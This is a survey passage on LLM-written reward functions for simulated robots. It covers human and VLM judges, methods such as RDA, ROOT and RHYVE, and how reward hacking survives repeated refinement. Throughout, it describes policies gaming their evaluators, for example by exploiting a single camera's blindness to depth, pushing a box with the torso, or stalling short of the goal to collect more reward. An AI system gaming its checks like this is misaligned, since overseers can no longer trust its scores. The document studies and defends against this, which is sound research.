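Human feedback improved both searches on all three tasks, by 46 to 123 Elo points. By the standard formula, people would prefer the policy trained with human feedback in roughly 57% to 67% of comparisons, a moderate advantage. These percentages are rough because Elo ratings take many comparisons to settle and all of these started at 1,500. The researchers also ran each search with only two random seeds.

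Using new evaluators guards against a search that is fitted to the preferences of ten particular people. Both groups judged videos, though, so they could still miss faults that the footage doesn't show.

The policies trained with human feedback scored higher even on the hand-written fitness measures than the policies that the searches had selected with those measures. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback for the humanoid and the hand was too sparse to guide improvements, since it covered little beyond speed or the number of steps to success. A person can tell GPT-4 what is wrong with a gait.

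One of their follow-up tests shows how misleading a hand-written fitness score can be. They trained new driving policies on the best rewards in heavier traffic. REvolve's policy got a fitness score of 0.68, not far below the human driver's 0.75. But its episodes lasted 135 steps on average, while the human completed all 1,000, a difference anyone watching would have noticed.

Human review took considerable effort, but training the driving policies took much longer. Ten people each made 20 comparisons per generation, or 1,400 over seven generations, which would take about 27 hours of viewing in total if they watched every clip in full. Training took about 50 hours per generation on 16 graphics processors, or roughly two weeks for one search.

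### Why experts still get rewards wrong

Engineers who design rewards by hand also watch policies and adjust the reward, and this method has known weaknesses. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, ran a controlled study in which experts designed rewards much as they would at work. The researchers found evidence of overfitting, meaning that a reward suits the learning set-up used to test it and may do worse under another.

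A reviewer never sees the effect of a reward function alone, because the video also reflects the training algorithm, its settings and luck. Suppose one algorithm explores so little that it never finds the cube without a large bonus for reaching. An engineer who tests only that algorithm will keep raising the bonus. A different algorithm that would have found the cube anyway may then learn to hover near it. Eureka has the same problem because its search always uses the same algorithm, and Ma and colleagues note that a reward can perform very differently when the settings change.

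To reduce this risk, reviewers can watch policies from several training runs, preferably including some trained with a second algorithm. The reward is the likely cause if the same bad behaviour keeps appearing, but may be fine if the behaviour appears only once.

Booth and colleagues identify another mistake in how experts think about rewards. The experts typically set each reward by judging how good an action was in a given situation. But training maximises the total reward over time, so rewards that are sensible individually can together define a bad task.

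A designer might give the arm a reward of −0.1 for every step, −1 for knocking the cube off the table and 1 for delivering it, with the episode ending when the cube is delivered or knocked off. A careful delivery that takes 25 steps then totals $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$, while knocking the cube off after three steps totals $-1 - 0.3 = -1.3$, which is higher. The problem would be obvious in a video, but a reader of the code would have to add up whole episodes to find it, because each number looks reasonable when the penalty for knocking the cube off is ten times the penalty for a step.

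This supports asking people to compare rollouts rather than assign points to actions. The study does not show that experts also judge whole rollouts badly, and comparing two videos is probably easier than predicting the total effect of a formula.

### What people miss on video

Some requirements are hard to check from video. An arm that squeezes a cube much too hard can look exactly like one that holds it gently. To judge force, a reviewer needs a force reading alongside the video or a test with a fragile object.

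Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an arm drops the cube in one episode in 50, a person who watches ten random episodes has only an 18% chance of seeing a drop. They would need to watch about 150 for a 95% chance. A program can count drops over thousands of simulated episodes, and the person can then watch the unusual ones.

*No Free Checker* compares about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour by availability (how cheap, early and frequent the judgements are) and credibility (how much a high score reveals about the task). The survey finds that credibility tends to fall as availability rises. It places human judgement closest to the intended task, but notes that people can be subjective or inconsistent and that their time is expensive.

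Researchers therefore often train models on human judgements to reduce the amount of reviewing people must do. The survey describes reward sketching, in which a person watches a recorded rollout and draws a curve from 0 to 1 showing how close the robot seems to be to finishing. A model learns from a small number of these curves and scores a much larger collection of rollouts. Other methods train a model on people's choices between rollouts. Both kinds of model reproduce a person's judgement reliably only for behaviour similar to what the person saw.

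### Vision-language models as judges

A VLM judge can often skip this training because it has already learned about images and language from other data. It receives frames from a rollout and a description of the task, and returns a score, a preference between two rollouts, or a written comment. In Eureka, a person wrote the comments for the running humanoid, and Ma and colleagues proposed as future work that a VLM watch the videos and write them instead. A 2025 system for the racing game Gran Turismo combines a VLM's preferences with human feedback, and Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent also uses a VLM to grade behaviour.

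VLM judges can check properties that are hard to write as code, such as whether a robot pushed a package or threw it. They can also look at every candidate in a large search. But a judge's accuracy on a mixed set of videos can overstate how useful it is. Suppose one rollout in ten succeeds, and a judge correctly labels 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. Out of 100 rollouts, it passes 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures, so half of the rollouts it passes are failures.

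Scoring many rollouts from each policy reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes, but not of its systematic ones. If the judge always mistakes a certain pose for success, a policy that has learned the pose will get a high average however many rollouts the judge scores.

How likely a policy is to learn such a pose depends on how the system uses the judge's score:

- **As the training reward.** The training algorithm adjusts the policy over millions of steps to raise the score, and so has many chances to find and reinforce a pose that fools the judge.
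- **To choose between finished policies.** Each policy has trained on ordinary reward code and has no direct incentive to fool the judge, but the search may still select one that does so by accident. If 1% of candidate rewards lead to such a policy, a search through 80 candidates has a 55% chance of including at least one.
- **As written feedback.** A mistaken comment can send the next revision in the wrong direction, but a person can read the comment and reject it.

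The last two uses are therefore safer than the first, though repeated rounds of selection reduce the difference. If every round keeps the rewards whose policies the judge rated highly, the search gradually favours whatever behaviour the judge rates highly, including behaviour it overrates by mistake.

### How a policy can exploit the camera

A single camera shows an object's position across the image much more clearly than its distance from the lens. In OpenAI's experiment, where people judged the behaviour, the robot exploited this by holding its gripper between the camera and the object.

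In a camera image, an error in the cube's position is much harder to see when it is towards the camera than when it is to the side. Suppose the camera is one metre from the marker and a 4 cm cube at the marker appears 40 pixels wide. If the cube is 2.5 cm to one side, which is the limit of PickCube's success test, it appears 25 pixels from the marker. If it is 2.5 cm too close to the camera, it stays in the middle of the picture and appears 41 pixels wide. An error of 10 cm towards the camera makes the cube only about 4 pixels wider, while the same error to the side moves it by 100 pixels.

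A VLM judge given only this picture will probably detect sideways errors but miss many errors in depth. If its score is the training reward, lining the cube up with the marker raises the reward a lot, while bringing it to the right distance adds almost nothing. The arm can then stop at whichever point is easiest to reach on the line between the camera and the marker. The policy would earn a high score without learning to place the cube, and the videos from that camera would look fine.

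A second camera at right angles to the first would show the 2.5 cm depth error as a shift of 25 pixels. If one view scores 1 and the other 0, averaging the scores still gives the policy a reward of 0.5, while taking the lower score gives it nothing. If training alternates between the cameras, a policy that looks right from only one position will lose reward whenever the system uses the other. Reviewers could also keep one camera out of training and use it only to check the finished policy.

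Even with more cameras, the gripper can hide the point of contact from every view, and no camera measures force. A judge that sees only a few frames can also miss brief events. PickCube's episodes last two and a half seconds, so five evenly spaced frames would be half a second apart, and a hard knock lasting a tenth of a second would appear in a frame only about one time in five.

Much of this is avoidable in a simulator, because code can measure the distance to the marker exactly and leave the VLM to judge how the robot moves.

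### Measuring whether a judge is exploitable

*No Free Checker* finds that researchers evaluate judges of robot behaviour in three main ways. They measure how often the judge agrees with human labels, how well a policy performs after training on the judge's scores, and how the judge performs against a search for inputs it gets wrong.

A VLM judge's agreement with human reviewers is the easiest thing to measure, but it is weak evidence about whether a policy will exploit the judge. A judge that is highly accurate on recorded videos could still fail in training, as Tien and colleagues' learned rewards did.

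Training a policy on the judge's scores gives stronger evidence, as long as someone grades the policy by another method. If the same judge provides both the training reward and the final grade, a policy that fools it will appear to have succeeded. A good result applies only to the tasks, cameras and training algorithm in the test. A policy trained for longer or with a larger network might exploit a weakness that the first policy did not, as happened with the traffic policies in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

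Deliberately searching for a judge's mistakes comes closest to measuring how exploitable it is. For example, a tester could move the cube along the camera's line of sight in the simulator, have the judge score each position, and compare the scores with the true distances. This takes minutes and needs no policy. It can expose a known kind of weakness, but a judge that passes may still have others.

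The survey compares families of methods and concludes broadly that cheaper and more frequent judgements tend to be less credible. It doesn't estimate how often a particular VLM judge will fail when a robot is trained on its judgements. It describes credibility as difficult to establish in robotics, partly because real robots are slow to test. Even deciding whether a task succeeded often depends on imperfect sensors, so researchers may lack a reliable answer to compare with the judge's. The survey ends with nine measurements that researchers should report so that others can check their claims.

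### When to make the comparison

A reviewer who judges a policy too early in training may prefer the wrong reward. After a short run, an arm rewarded heavily for reaching may already hover beside the cube, while an arm with a better reward still moves aimlessly, so the first arm looks better on video. With more training, the second arm might learn to lift the cube while the first continues to hover.

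Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, a preprint, studied when such comparisons become reliable. Their method pauses training and makes one copy of the learner for each candidate reward. It trains each copy briefly on its own reward, then grades all of them with the same measure of the task:

$$J_t(h_k) = \text{Eval}\big(\text{Train}(z_t, h_k, L)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the saved learner at time $t$, $h_k$ is one of the candidate rewards, and $L$ is the length of the extra training. The saved learner includes the policy, the network that estimates future reward, and the state of the training algorithm. Every copy starts from the same saved learner, so differences in their results don't come from different starting networks or early experience.

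The method repeats this at several points in training and checks the winner's margin and whether the same reward wins again. If one reward wins consistently, training uses it throughout. If an early winner later loses to another reward, training starts with the first and switches to the second. If the results are unclear, the method doesn't switch. The amount of testing grows with the number of pauses, the number of rewards and the length of each test, so Wu and colleagues recommend the method only for a small set of candidates.

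The main task was a simulated arm opening a cabinet, with three candidate rewards: a dense one to guide early learning, one that stayed close to the true task, and an alternative for later training. While the policy was weak, the rankings were unstable or favoured the dense reward. Later, a different reward consistently ranked first. Longer tests revealed this earlier in training but took more computation.

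The researchers then compared several training schedules, running each one eight times. The warm-up is the initial period of training on the dense reward, and the lengths are those used in the paper.

| Schedule | Highest success score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| One-off selection of the task-based reward | 0.228 | 0.022 |
| Warm-up of 50, then a direct switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
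| Warm-up of 100, then a direct switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Warm-up of 50, then a switch with potential-based shaping | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The warm-up of 50 with a direct switch did best, but doubling the warm-up removed most of the gain in the highest score. Adding potential-based shaping at the switch also made the results worse. That shaping used the old network's estimates of future reward as its potential, and Wu and colleagues warn that these estimates can be out of date or noisy. Results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers don't claim the schedule is best in general.

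Under all five schedules, the score fell to less than half its peak by the end of training. A video recorded at the peak could therefore show a very different policy from the final one. Ma and colleagues graded each final Eureka training run by its best result from ten saved policies, so their benchmark scores don't show whether performance later collapsed. A reviewer should watch the saved policy that the robot will use.

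Wu and colleagues also tested two sets of rewards written by language models on the cabinet task. A warm-up of 50 raised the average highest score from 0.145 to 0.207 for the set that people had lightly curated, and from 0.211 to 0.639 for the set with minimal filtering. Choosing the schedule from separate runs gave 0.298 and 0.800 respectively, but with only five runs each. A reference method that could use information unavailable in practice scored 0.369 on the minimally filtered set, below both practical schedules. It had two runs, and the comparison may have used different seeds, so the ranking of these methods is very uncertain.

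The evidence comes mainly from this one cabinet task. It supports the claim that comparing rewards can be misleading while the policy is weak, but it doesn't show how long the policy must train before reviewers can trust the comparison. The method also ranks rewards only by task success, so a reward that teaches the arm to slam the door isn't ranked lower for it.

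## Refinement guided by diagnosed failures

A refinement loop that grades reward functions only by task success can accept one that teaches a robot arm to slam a door, and training statistics like Eureka's may not reveal the slam. Newer systems therefore examine the trained policy's behaviour, or apply simple rules to its training record, and tell the language model what went wrong before it revises the code. This seems to help, particularly when the instruction specifies how the robot should do the task, but it is harder to show that the diagnosis causes the improvement.

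### The Reward Design Agent

Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent (RDA) around GPT-5, which writes the rewards and also judges the policies during the search. The search works like this:

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into roughly five to ten subtasks and writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of terms for those subtasks.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate and records three rollouts.
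3. GPT-5 receives images from each rollout, along with the values of the reward terms. For every subtask it describes the behaviour, gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score.
4. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average score and collects the explanations into a summary of recurring failures.
5. GPT-5 rewrites at most one subtask, then revises the reward code to address the failures. The loop returns to step 2.

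RDA runs five rounds, with four candidates per round for tabletop tasks and eight for humanoid tasks. In step 3, it prompts the model to look for unintended strategies, such as crawling to a place the robot should walk to.

Eureka keeps the candidate reward function with the best benchmark score, but RDA keeps the one that produces the behaviour GPT-5 rates highest. RDA therefore changes both the feedback that the language model gets and the criterion for selecting its reward functions.

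### The humanoid that pushed with its torso

In the package task, a humanoid has to move a box to a target. The box is an 80 cm cube but weighs only about 2.6 kg, based on the density in the environment code. The code counts a delivery as successful once the box is within 10 cm of the target horizontally, and the episode then ends. Because this check ignores height, a box flying over the target counts as delivered, so throwing the box is a good strategy for a policy trained to succeed.

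In RDA, a humanoid was instructed to put both hands behind a box and push it smoothly. One policy instead crouched, leaned its torso against the box and slid it towards the target. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box a score of 0.5, citing a hand-contact value of only 0.14 at one step and 0.25 a little later, on a scale where 1 is full contact. Its diagnosis was that the rewards for forward motion had outweighed the reward for using the hands.

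GPT-5 then rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and changed the code to match. Let $l$ and $r$ be the contact scores of the left and right hands, and $f$ the reward for moving the box forward. The new forward reward is

$$f \times \min(l, r).$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.8, the left hand scores 0.5 and the right hand 0.1. The old code could give the full 0.8 for forward motion and add a separate term for the average contact. The new code multiplies $f$ by the lower hand score, which gives 0.08. When contact is a separate term, a robot can ignore it and make up the loss by pushing faster. With multiplication, a robot that pushes without one of its hands gets almost no reward. The revised code applies the same condition to the reward for getting closer to the target.

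The contact score is still a proxy, since it measures how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face. Under the formula in the revised code, a palm pressed firmly against the box 20 cm from the centre scores about 0.36, while a hand hovering 2 cm behind the centre scores about 0.89. The humanoid could satisfy the condition by tucking its hands in front of its chest and still push with its torso, so someone would have to watch the next policy to check whether it does.

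On this task, success reached 1.0 within the first two rounds, when the rated alignment with the instruction was only 0.30. Alignment rose to 0.68 by the end of the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward. A search guided only by success would have had nothing left to improve after the second round. The final rating still fell between "partially correct" and "mostly correct" on the judge's scale.

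### What the diagnosis missed

The paper also shows a rollout in which the box comes to rest near the target at about step 312 and stays there until the episode ends at step 499, without registering success. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement. The initial reward for the task suggests another explanation. Success gives a one-off bonus of 8 and ends the episode, while the other terms give up to 1.1 per step. With the training discount of 0.98, a reward of $r$ per step, continued indefinitely, adds up to a discounted total of $50r$, which exceeds 8 once $r$ is above 0.16. Leaving the box still just outside the target gives about 0.19 per step from the terms for closeness and stopping alone. The humanoid can therefore collect more reward by never finishing, like the arm that hovers beside the cube.

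Some of the terms have different names, so this may not be the reward that trained the policy in the rollout. But a visual judge would easily overlook this kind of fault, because the video shows only that the box stopped short. Finding the reason requires adding up the rewards.

RDA's diagnosis worked better on PlugCharger, a ManiSkill task in which an arm has to push a charger into a socket with a tolerance of 5 mm. A policy trained on an early reward stopped with the charger in front of the socket. GPT-5 identified that the reward had nearly levelled off there, so pushing further would have earned little more. It added a term that climbs steeply over the last centimetre. Under the initial reward, closing a 1 cm gap added about 0.36 per step, excluding the success bonus. The new term adds up to about 1.26 for the same movement.

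### Results across two benchmarks

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 12 tasks from ManiSkill and 4 from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot. Both systems used GPT-5 with the same instructions and computing budget. A different model, GPT-4.1, rated the final policies from video.

| Benchmark | Reward | Rated alignment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
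| ManiSkill | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ManiSkill | Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ManiSkill | Success flag only | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| HumanoidBench | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| HumanoidBench | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| HumanoidBench | Human-written | 0.25 | 0.08 |

RDA and Eureka did almost equally well on the tabletop tasks, where there are fewer undesirable ways to succeed. On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions much more closely but succeeded slightly less often. This may be because some of Eureka's successes came from shortcuts such as throwing, though with four tasks the difference could also be noise.

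To find out which part of RDA mattered, the researchers added its components to Eureka one at a time, using only PlugCharger and the package task:

| Version | Rated alignment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Starting each round from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Adding visual analysis of rollouts | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Adding subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Visual analysis accounts for nearly all of the gain in alignment. But these figures appear to be averages over the two tasks, and Eureka never solved PlugCharger. If the package scores are the ones given earlier, alignment rose from 0.28 to 0.68 on the package task and from about 0.34 to 1.00 on PlugCharger, so more than half of the improvement came from a task that Eureka had failed. The rest came from correcting a policy that succeeded in the wrong way. Both improvements are useful, but only the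 correction on the package task reduced reward hacking.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the written diagnosis from the effect of how candidates are chosen. RDA uses the visual scores to choose which reward to keep, so adding visual analysis probably changed both the diagnosis and the choice. A system that used the scores to choose among candidates, but sent GPT-5 only Eureka's statistics, might achieve much of the same gain.

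### How far the ratings can carry the result

GPT-4.1 gave every alignment score in these tables, and no people rated the policies. Lee and colleagues chose it instead of GPT-5 to reduce bias towards the model that guided the search. This is sensible, but two models from the same company, looking at the same kind of footage, may well miss the same things. The researchers say they divided ratings of 1 to 5 by 5, which can't give less than 0.2, yet the human-written package reward has a score of 0.08. They may have rescaled the ratings in some other way, which would leave the ranking the same.

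Each task's 60 ratings come from only three random seeds, so they represent far fewer than 60 independent results. Adding seeds would take a lot of compute, since a single RDA search on a humanoid task takes 240 to 360 hours of GPU time.

RDA also has trouble when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it. An accurate diagnosis of each subtask doesn't solve this, because the policy has to give up some reward from one subtask to learn the next.

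### Common mistakes in generated rewards

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues studied a setting that needs less compute, so they could run more controls. Most of their tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor is a harder search through a corridor. The language model was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

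One generated reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so it learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Ten forward steps added up to as much reward as another generated function gave for picking up the key. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, because many small rewards outweigh the reward for completing the task. The agent that rode a bicycle in circles around its goal exploited the same kind of fault.

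The other common problem was that the language model's code made wrong assumptions about the simulator. In MiniGrid, for example, action 0 turns the agent left, but some generated code treated action numbers as compass directions. In a few cases the bonuses may have been too small to help, though this was hard to distinguish from a failure of training.

The method trains a policy for 500 episodes, checks the result against simple rules, and sends the old code, the statistics and any warnings back to the language model. If the average return is above 0.5 but success is below 20%, the program warns of reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping is too weak. A third rule detects stalled learning, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied in the standard MiniGrid runs. After up to three revisions, the system trains a new policy from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

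In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first reward function gave the agent 0.01 per step for carrying the key before opening the door, and the short training run reached 29% success. The first revision removed that bonus and raised success to 67%. The second added bonuses for exploration and reached 78%. The final version dropped the continuous bonuses again and penalised the agent for staying still too long, and the fully trained policy succeeded 99% of the time.

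### How much depends on the first attempt

Before refinement, generated rewards for DoorKey-8×8 gave an average success rate of 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points over ten runs. That is close to the largest spread possible for a score between 0 and 100, so most of the rewards must have worked almost perfectly or hardly at all.

To test whether this was luck in training, Wang and colleagues trained with the same reward on ten random seeds. Success varied by only 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 points when they kept the seed fixed and changed the reward. When they trained each of five rewards on each of five seeds, the reward accounted for about 96% of the variance (uncertainty interval 66% to 100%). On KeyCorridor, the estimate was 50% (interval 0% to 90%).

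Refinement has clear potential on DoorKey-8×8, because replacing a bad reward with a good one greatly changes the results. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the reward accounted for only about 7% of the variance, so revising the code is less likely to help, though the 7% estimate is also very uncertain.

### General advice or a specific diagnosis

Wang and colleagues compared full refinement with two weaker versions. The metrics-only version gave the language model the success rate and average reward and asked it to improve the code. The second version also gave it a fixed list of common mistakes, without identifying which one had occurred.

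| What the language model received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only, no language model | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt, no feedback | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revisions with metrics only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revisions with metrics and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revisions with metrics, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Asking for another attempt isn't enough, since on KeyCorridor the metrics-only revisions did no better than no generated reward. The fixed list accounted for most of the improvement there. The specific warnings came with a further gain of 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. On DoorKey-8×8, nearly all of the gap comes from one seed, where the version with only the fixed list succeeded 1% of the time. Without that seed, both versions average about 97%.

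So a good part of what looks like diagnosis may be general advice that the first prompt could have included. The researchers tested this by giving the one-shot generator a complete description of the simulator and the same advice. Refinement then started from exactly the same initial reward. They tried three language models, with ten paired runs for each row:

| Language model | Task | One informed attempt | After refinement |
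|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but refinement may still have an effect. Five of the six averages rose, and some had little room to rise. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four runs improved and six stayed the same. The test can't give a p-value below 0.125 with only four changes, so this result could not have been significant after correction. Still, the better prompt removed much of the need for refinement, and errors in using the simulator's interface disappeared from the rewards that Wang and colleagues evaluated.

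Search without diagnosis also did well. Generating three rewards and keeping the best gave 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. The researchers also compared diagnostic refinement with a small search that used only metrics, giving both the same number of language-model calls and training episodes. The search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, while refinement averaged 94.6% and 46.5%, but again neither difference was clear.

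### When the diagnosis is wrong

The rule for reward hacking doesn't distinguish an exploited reward from a half-learned task. Suppose a reward function gives 0.5 for picking up the key and 0.5 for opening the door. An agent that has learned both steps but can't yet find the goal has a return of about 1 and a success rate near zero. The program then issues a reward-hacking warning, although the agent may just need more training.

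In a rerun with three seeds, removing this rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms had caused the language model to damage rewards that were working. That is plausible, but in the same rerun, removing the rule for stalled learning lowered success from 71% to 18%, even though that rule could never have applied. Differences this large evidently arise by chance with three seeds.

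Tests on simulated running robots give better evidence of harm. These tasks have no success test, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while the return was around 2,000. It therefore warned of reward hacking in every round, and the language model kept removing useful reward terms. On Hopper, refinement under these warnings reached an average return of 525, compared with 882 for training on the simulator's ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes. Replacing the faulty rule with one based on the trend in return stopped the false alarms but didn't produce a clear improvement.

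These experiments measured success rates but not how many policies exploited their rewards before and after refinement. This omission matters less than usual in a grid world, where reaching the goal is essentially the whole task. If an agent stops walking in circles and starts reaching the goal, its success rate rises.

### ROOT and user-specified gaits

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis on tasks defined mainly by how the robot moves. A simulated four-legged robot had to trot, pace or canter, and a simpler four-legged model called Ant had to crawl sideways like a crab or creep like a spider. A robot that was supposed to trot could earn plenty of reward for forward speed by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones.

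ROOT stores every reward it tries in a tree, together with the trained policy, its measurements and a written critique of the video. A language model plays two roles that debate which earlier reward to return to and what to change, and a third that decides. If a revision makes the gait worse, the search can go back to an earlier branch. The prompt also instructs the model to rely on the simulator's measurements over the video critique when they conflict, which gives some protection against errors in the critique.

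For the evaluation, three vision-language models that were not used in the search rated posture and coordination from 1 to 5. A program separately scored the movement from the simulator's data, mainly by checking which feet touched the ground together.

| Gait | Rating, Eureka | Rating, ROOT | Measured accuracy, Eureka | Measured accuracy, ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 4.67 | 4.67 | 79.6% | 86.8% |
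| Pace | 4.56 | 4.50 | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| Canter | 2.78 | 3.61 | 0.8% | 70.5% |
| Crab crawl | 2.56 | 4.44 | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| Spider creep | 2.06 | 3.89 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

ROOT's advantage was small on the trot and pace and very large on the three less familiar movements, but it did not have the highest measured accuracy on any of those three. Text2Reward, for example, reached 65.2% on the crab crawl. When people compared pairs of videos for these three tasks, they preferred ROOT to the other methods in 51% (practically an even split) to 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

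The two measures sometimes disagreed badly. The judges gave a trot produced by Yu and colleagues' method 4.61 out of 5, almost the same as ROOT's, although its measured accuracy was only 9.8%. That measure also depends on speed, smoothness and staying upright, so it may understate how good the footwork was. Still, the mismatch is a reason to treat RDA's alignment figures cautiously, since RDA has no comparable physical measurement of how closely its policies followed the instructions.

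Sadikoglu and colleagues also tested ROOT with parts removed on the canter, crab crawl and spider creep. Without the record of earlier attempts, average accuracy fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, even though the model still received a critique of the current video. Removing the critique as well lowered it to 1.9%. On these tasks, a critique of the latest attempt was therefore of limited use without a record of earlier corrections and their effects. They didn't remove the critique while keeping the history, so the value of visual feedback in the complete system remains unknown. They evaluated each selected policy with three seeds but didn't repeat the search, so the reported spread doesn't show how often a new search would do as well.

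The trotting policy also worked on a real robot. It kept the diagonal pattern of footfalls over seven or eight trials, with smoother foot contacts and less jerky joint motion than the manufacturer's controller, which synchronized the diagonal legs more closely.

### Separating the diagnosis from the search

Feedback from a diagnosis seems to help most when it contains information that the benchmark score lacks. In the package task, success had already reached its maximum, so only another source of information could have moved the humanoid from leaning on the box to using its hands. The benchmark score is also a poor measure of whether a robot is cantering. On DoorKey-8×8, success already captures nearly everything that matters, and general advice, a stronger language model or a few extra candidates did about as well as a specific diagnosis.

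None of the three studies fully isolates the effect of telling the language model what went wrong. RDA also changes how the search selects rewards, ROOT adds a memory of past attempts, and the closest controlled comparison, in the grid worlds, was too small to be conclusive. A direct test would keep the candidates and the selection rule fixed, then base one group of revisions on the correct diagnosis and another on a diagnosis written for a different policy. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would come from the extra attempts and general advice. Reviewers would also need to count the policies that still score highly in the wrong way, because a higher average rating could hide a few of them.

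## Reward hacking that survives repeated refinement

A refinement loop optimises both policies and reward functions. Within a round, the training algorithm adjusts each policy to earn more reward. Between rounds, the loop keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest with its evaluator, which may be a success test, a VLM judge or a person. If the evaluator gives full marks to a humanoid that throws the package, the loop keeps the reward function that produced the throwing, and the next round starts from it. A revision may remove a known fault, but each new candidate may also produce other behaviour that the evaluator wrongly scores highly.

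### The odds across 40 candidates

Suppose each candidate reward has a 10% chance of training a policy that gets a high score by a hack. The chance that at least one of $n$ candidates does so is

$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

which is 57% for a round of eight and 98.5% for five rounds, or 40 candidates. Now add a check that catches 90% of hacks. Each candidate then has a 1% chance of being a hack that gets past the check, and the chance that at least one of the 40 does is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or 33%. To bring this below 5%, the check would have to catch nearly 99% of hacks.

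If hacks score higher than honest solutions, the loop will pick one whenever one gets through, and searching longer makes this more likely. If they only tie, searching longer makes little difference. Suppose 30% of candidates solve the task properly, 10% hack it, and all of these get a perfect score. A loop that breaks ties at random then picks a hack about one time in four, whether it has eight candidates or 40. The 90% check lowers this to about one in 31.

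These figures assume that candidates have independent faults, which is unlikely when one language model writes them all from the same prompt. In the extreme case, either all 40 share a fault or none do. The chance of a hack is then only 10%, but when it happens the loop has no sound candidate to choose instead. The check's misses may also cluster, since a judge that can't detect depth will pass every policy that exploits depth. A catch rate measured on typical policies may be too optimistic as well. *Whether or Where?* (2026) makes this point about language models, where researchers usually grade a reward model by its average accuracy even though selection concentrates on the few outputs it scores highest.

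Good feedback could lower the 10% rate. If it halved the rate every round, the chance of at least one hack among the 40 candidates would still be 80%, because the chance in the first round alone is 57%. The chance in the last round would be only 5%, but a search that returns the best reward from any round, as Eureka's does, can lose much of this benefit because an early hack with a high score can still be selected. If the feedback halved the rate every round and the check caught 90% of hacks, the chance that one gets through would fall to 14%.

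### When more search makes the result worse

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small worked example with five possible outputs. The best one has a true value of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.8, and comes up 16% of the time. Two poor outputs have higher proxy scores but come up only 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. Drawing $n$ outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gives these averages:

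| Outputs drawn | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight draws usually include the best output and neither of the two rare bad ones, but with forty draws a bad one usually appears and is selected because it has the highest proxy score. The proxy score rises with each row of the table, so someone who saw only that column would keep increasing the number of draws.

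Wahi chose the numbers to illustrate the effect, and other numbers give other patterns. When the proxy overrates the most common output instead, selection lowers true quality from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possibilities: as selection gets stronger, true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. A designer can't tell which applies without a second measure of quality.

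The same problem appears in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots whose policies take in images and an instruction. The policy proposes several candidate actions, and a verifier picks the one with the highest predicted score. As the number of candidates grew, the verifier increasingly picked actions whose predicted scores were too high. Picking at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, helped only modestly.

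### Lucky scores

A winning score can also be too high by luck. If eight policies each succeed half the time and each is tested on ten episodes, the best of the eight will score about 72% on average, even though none has hacked its reward.

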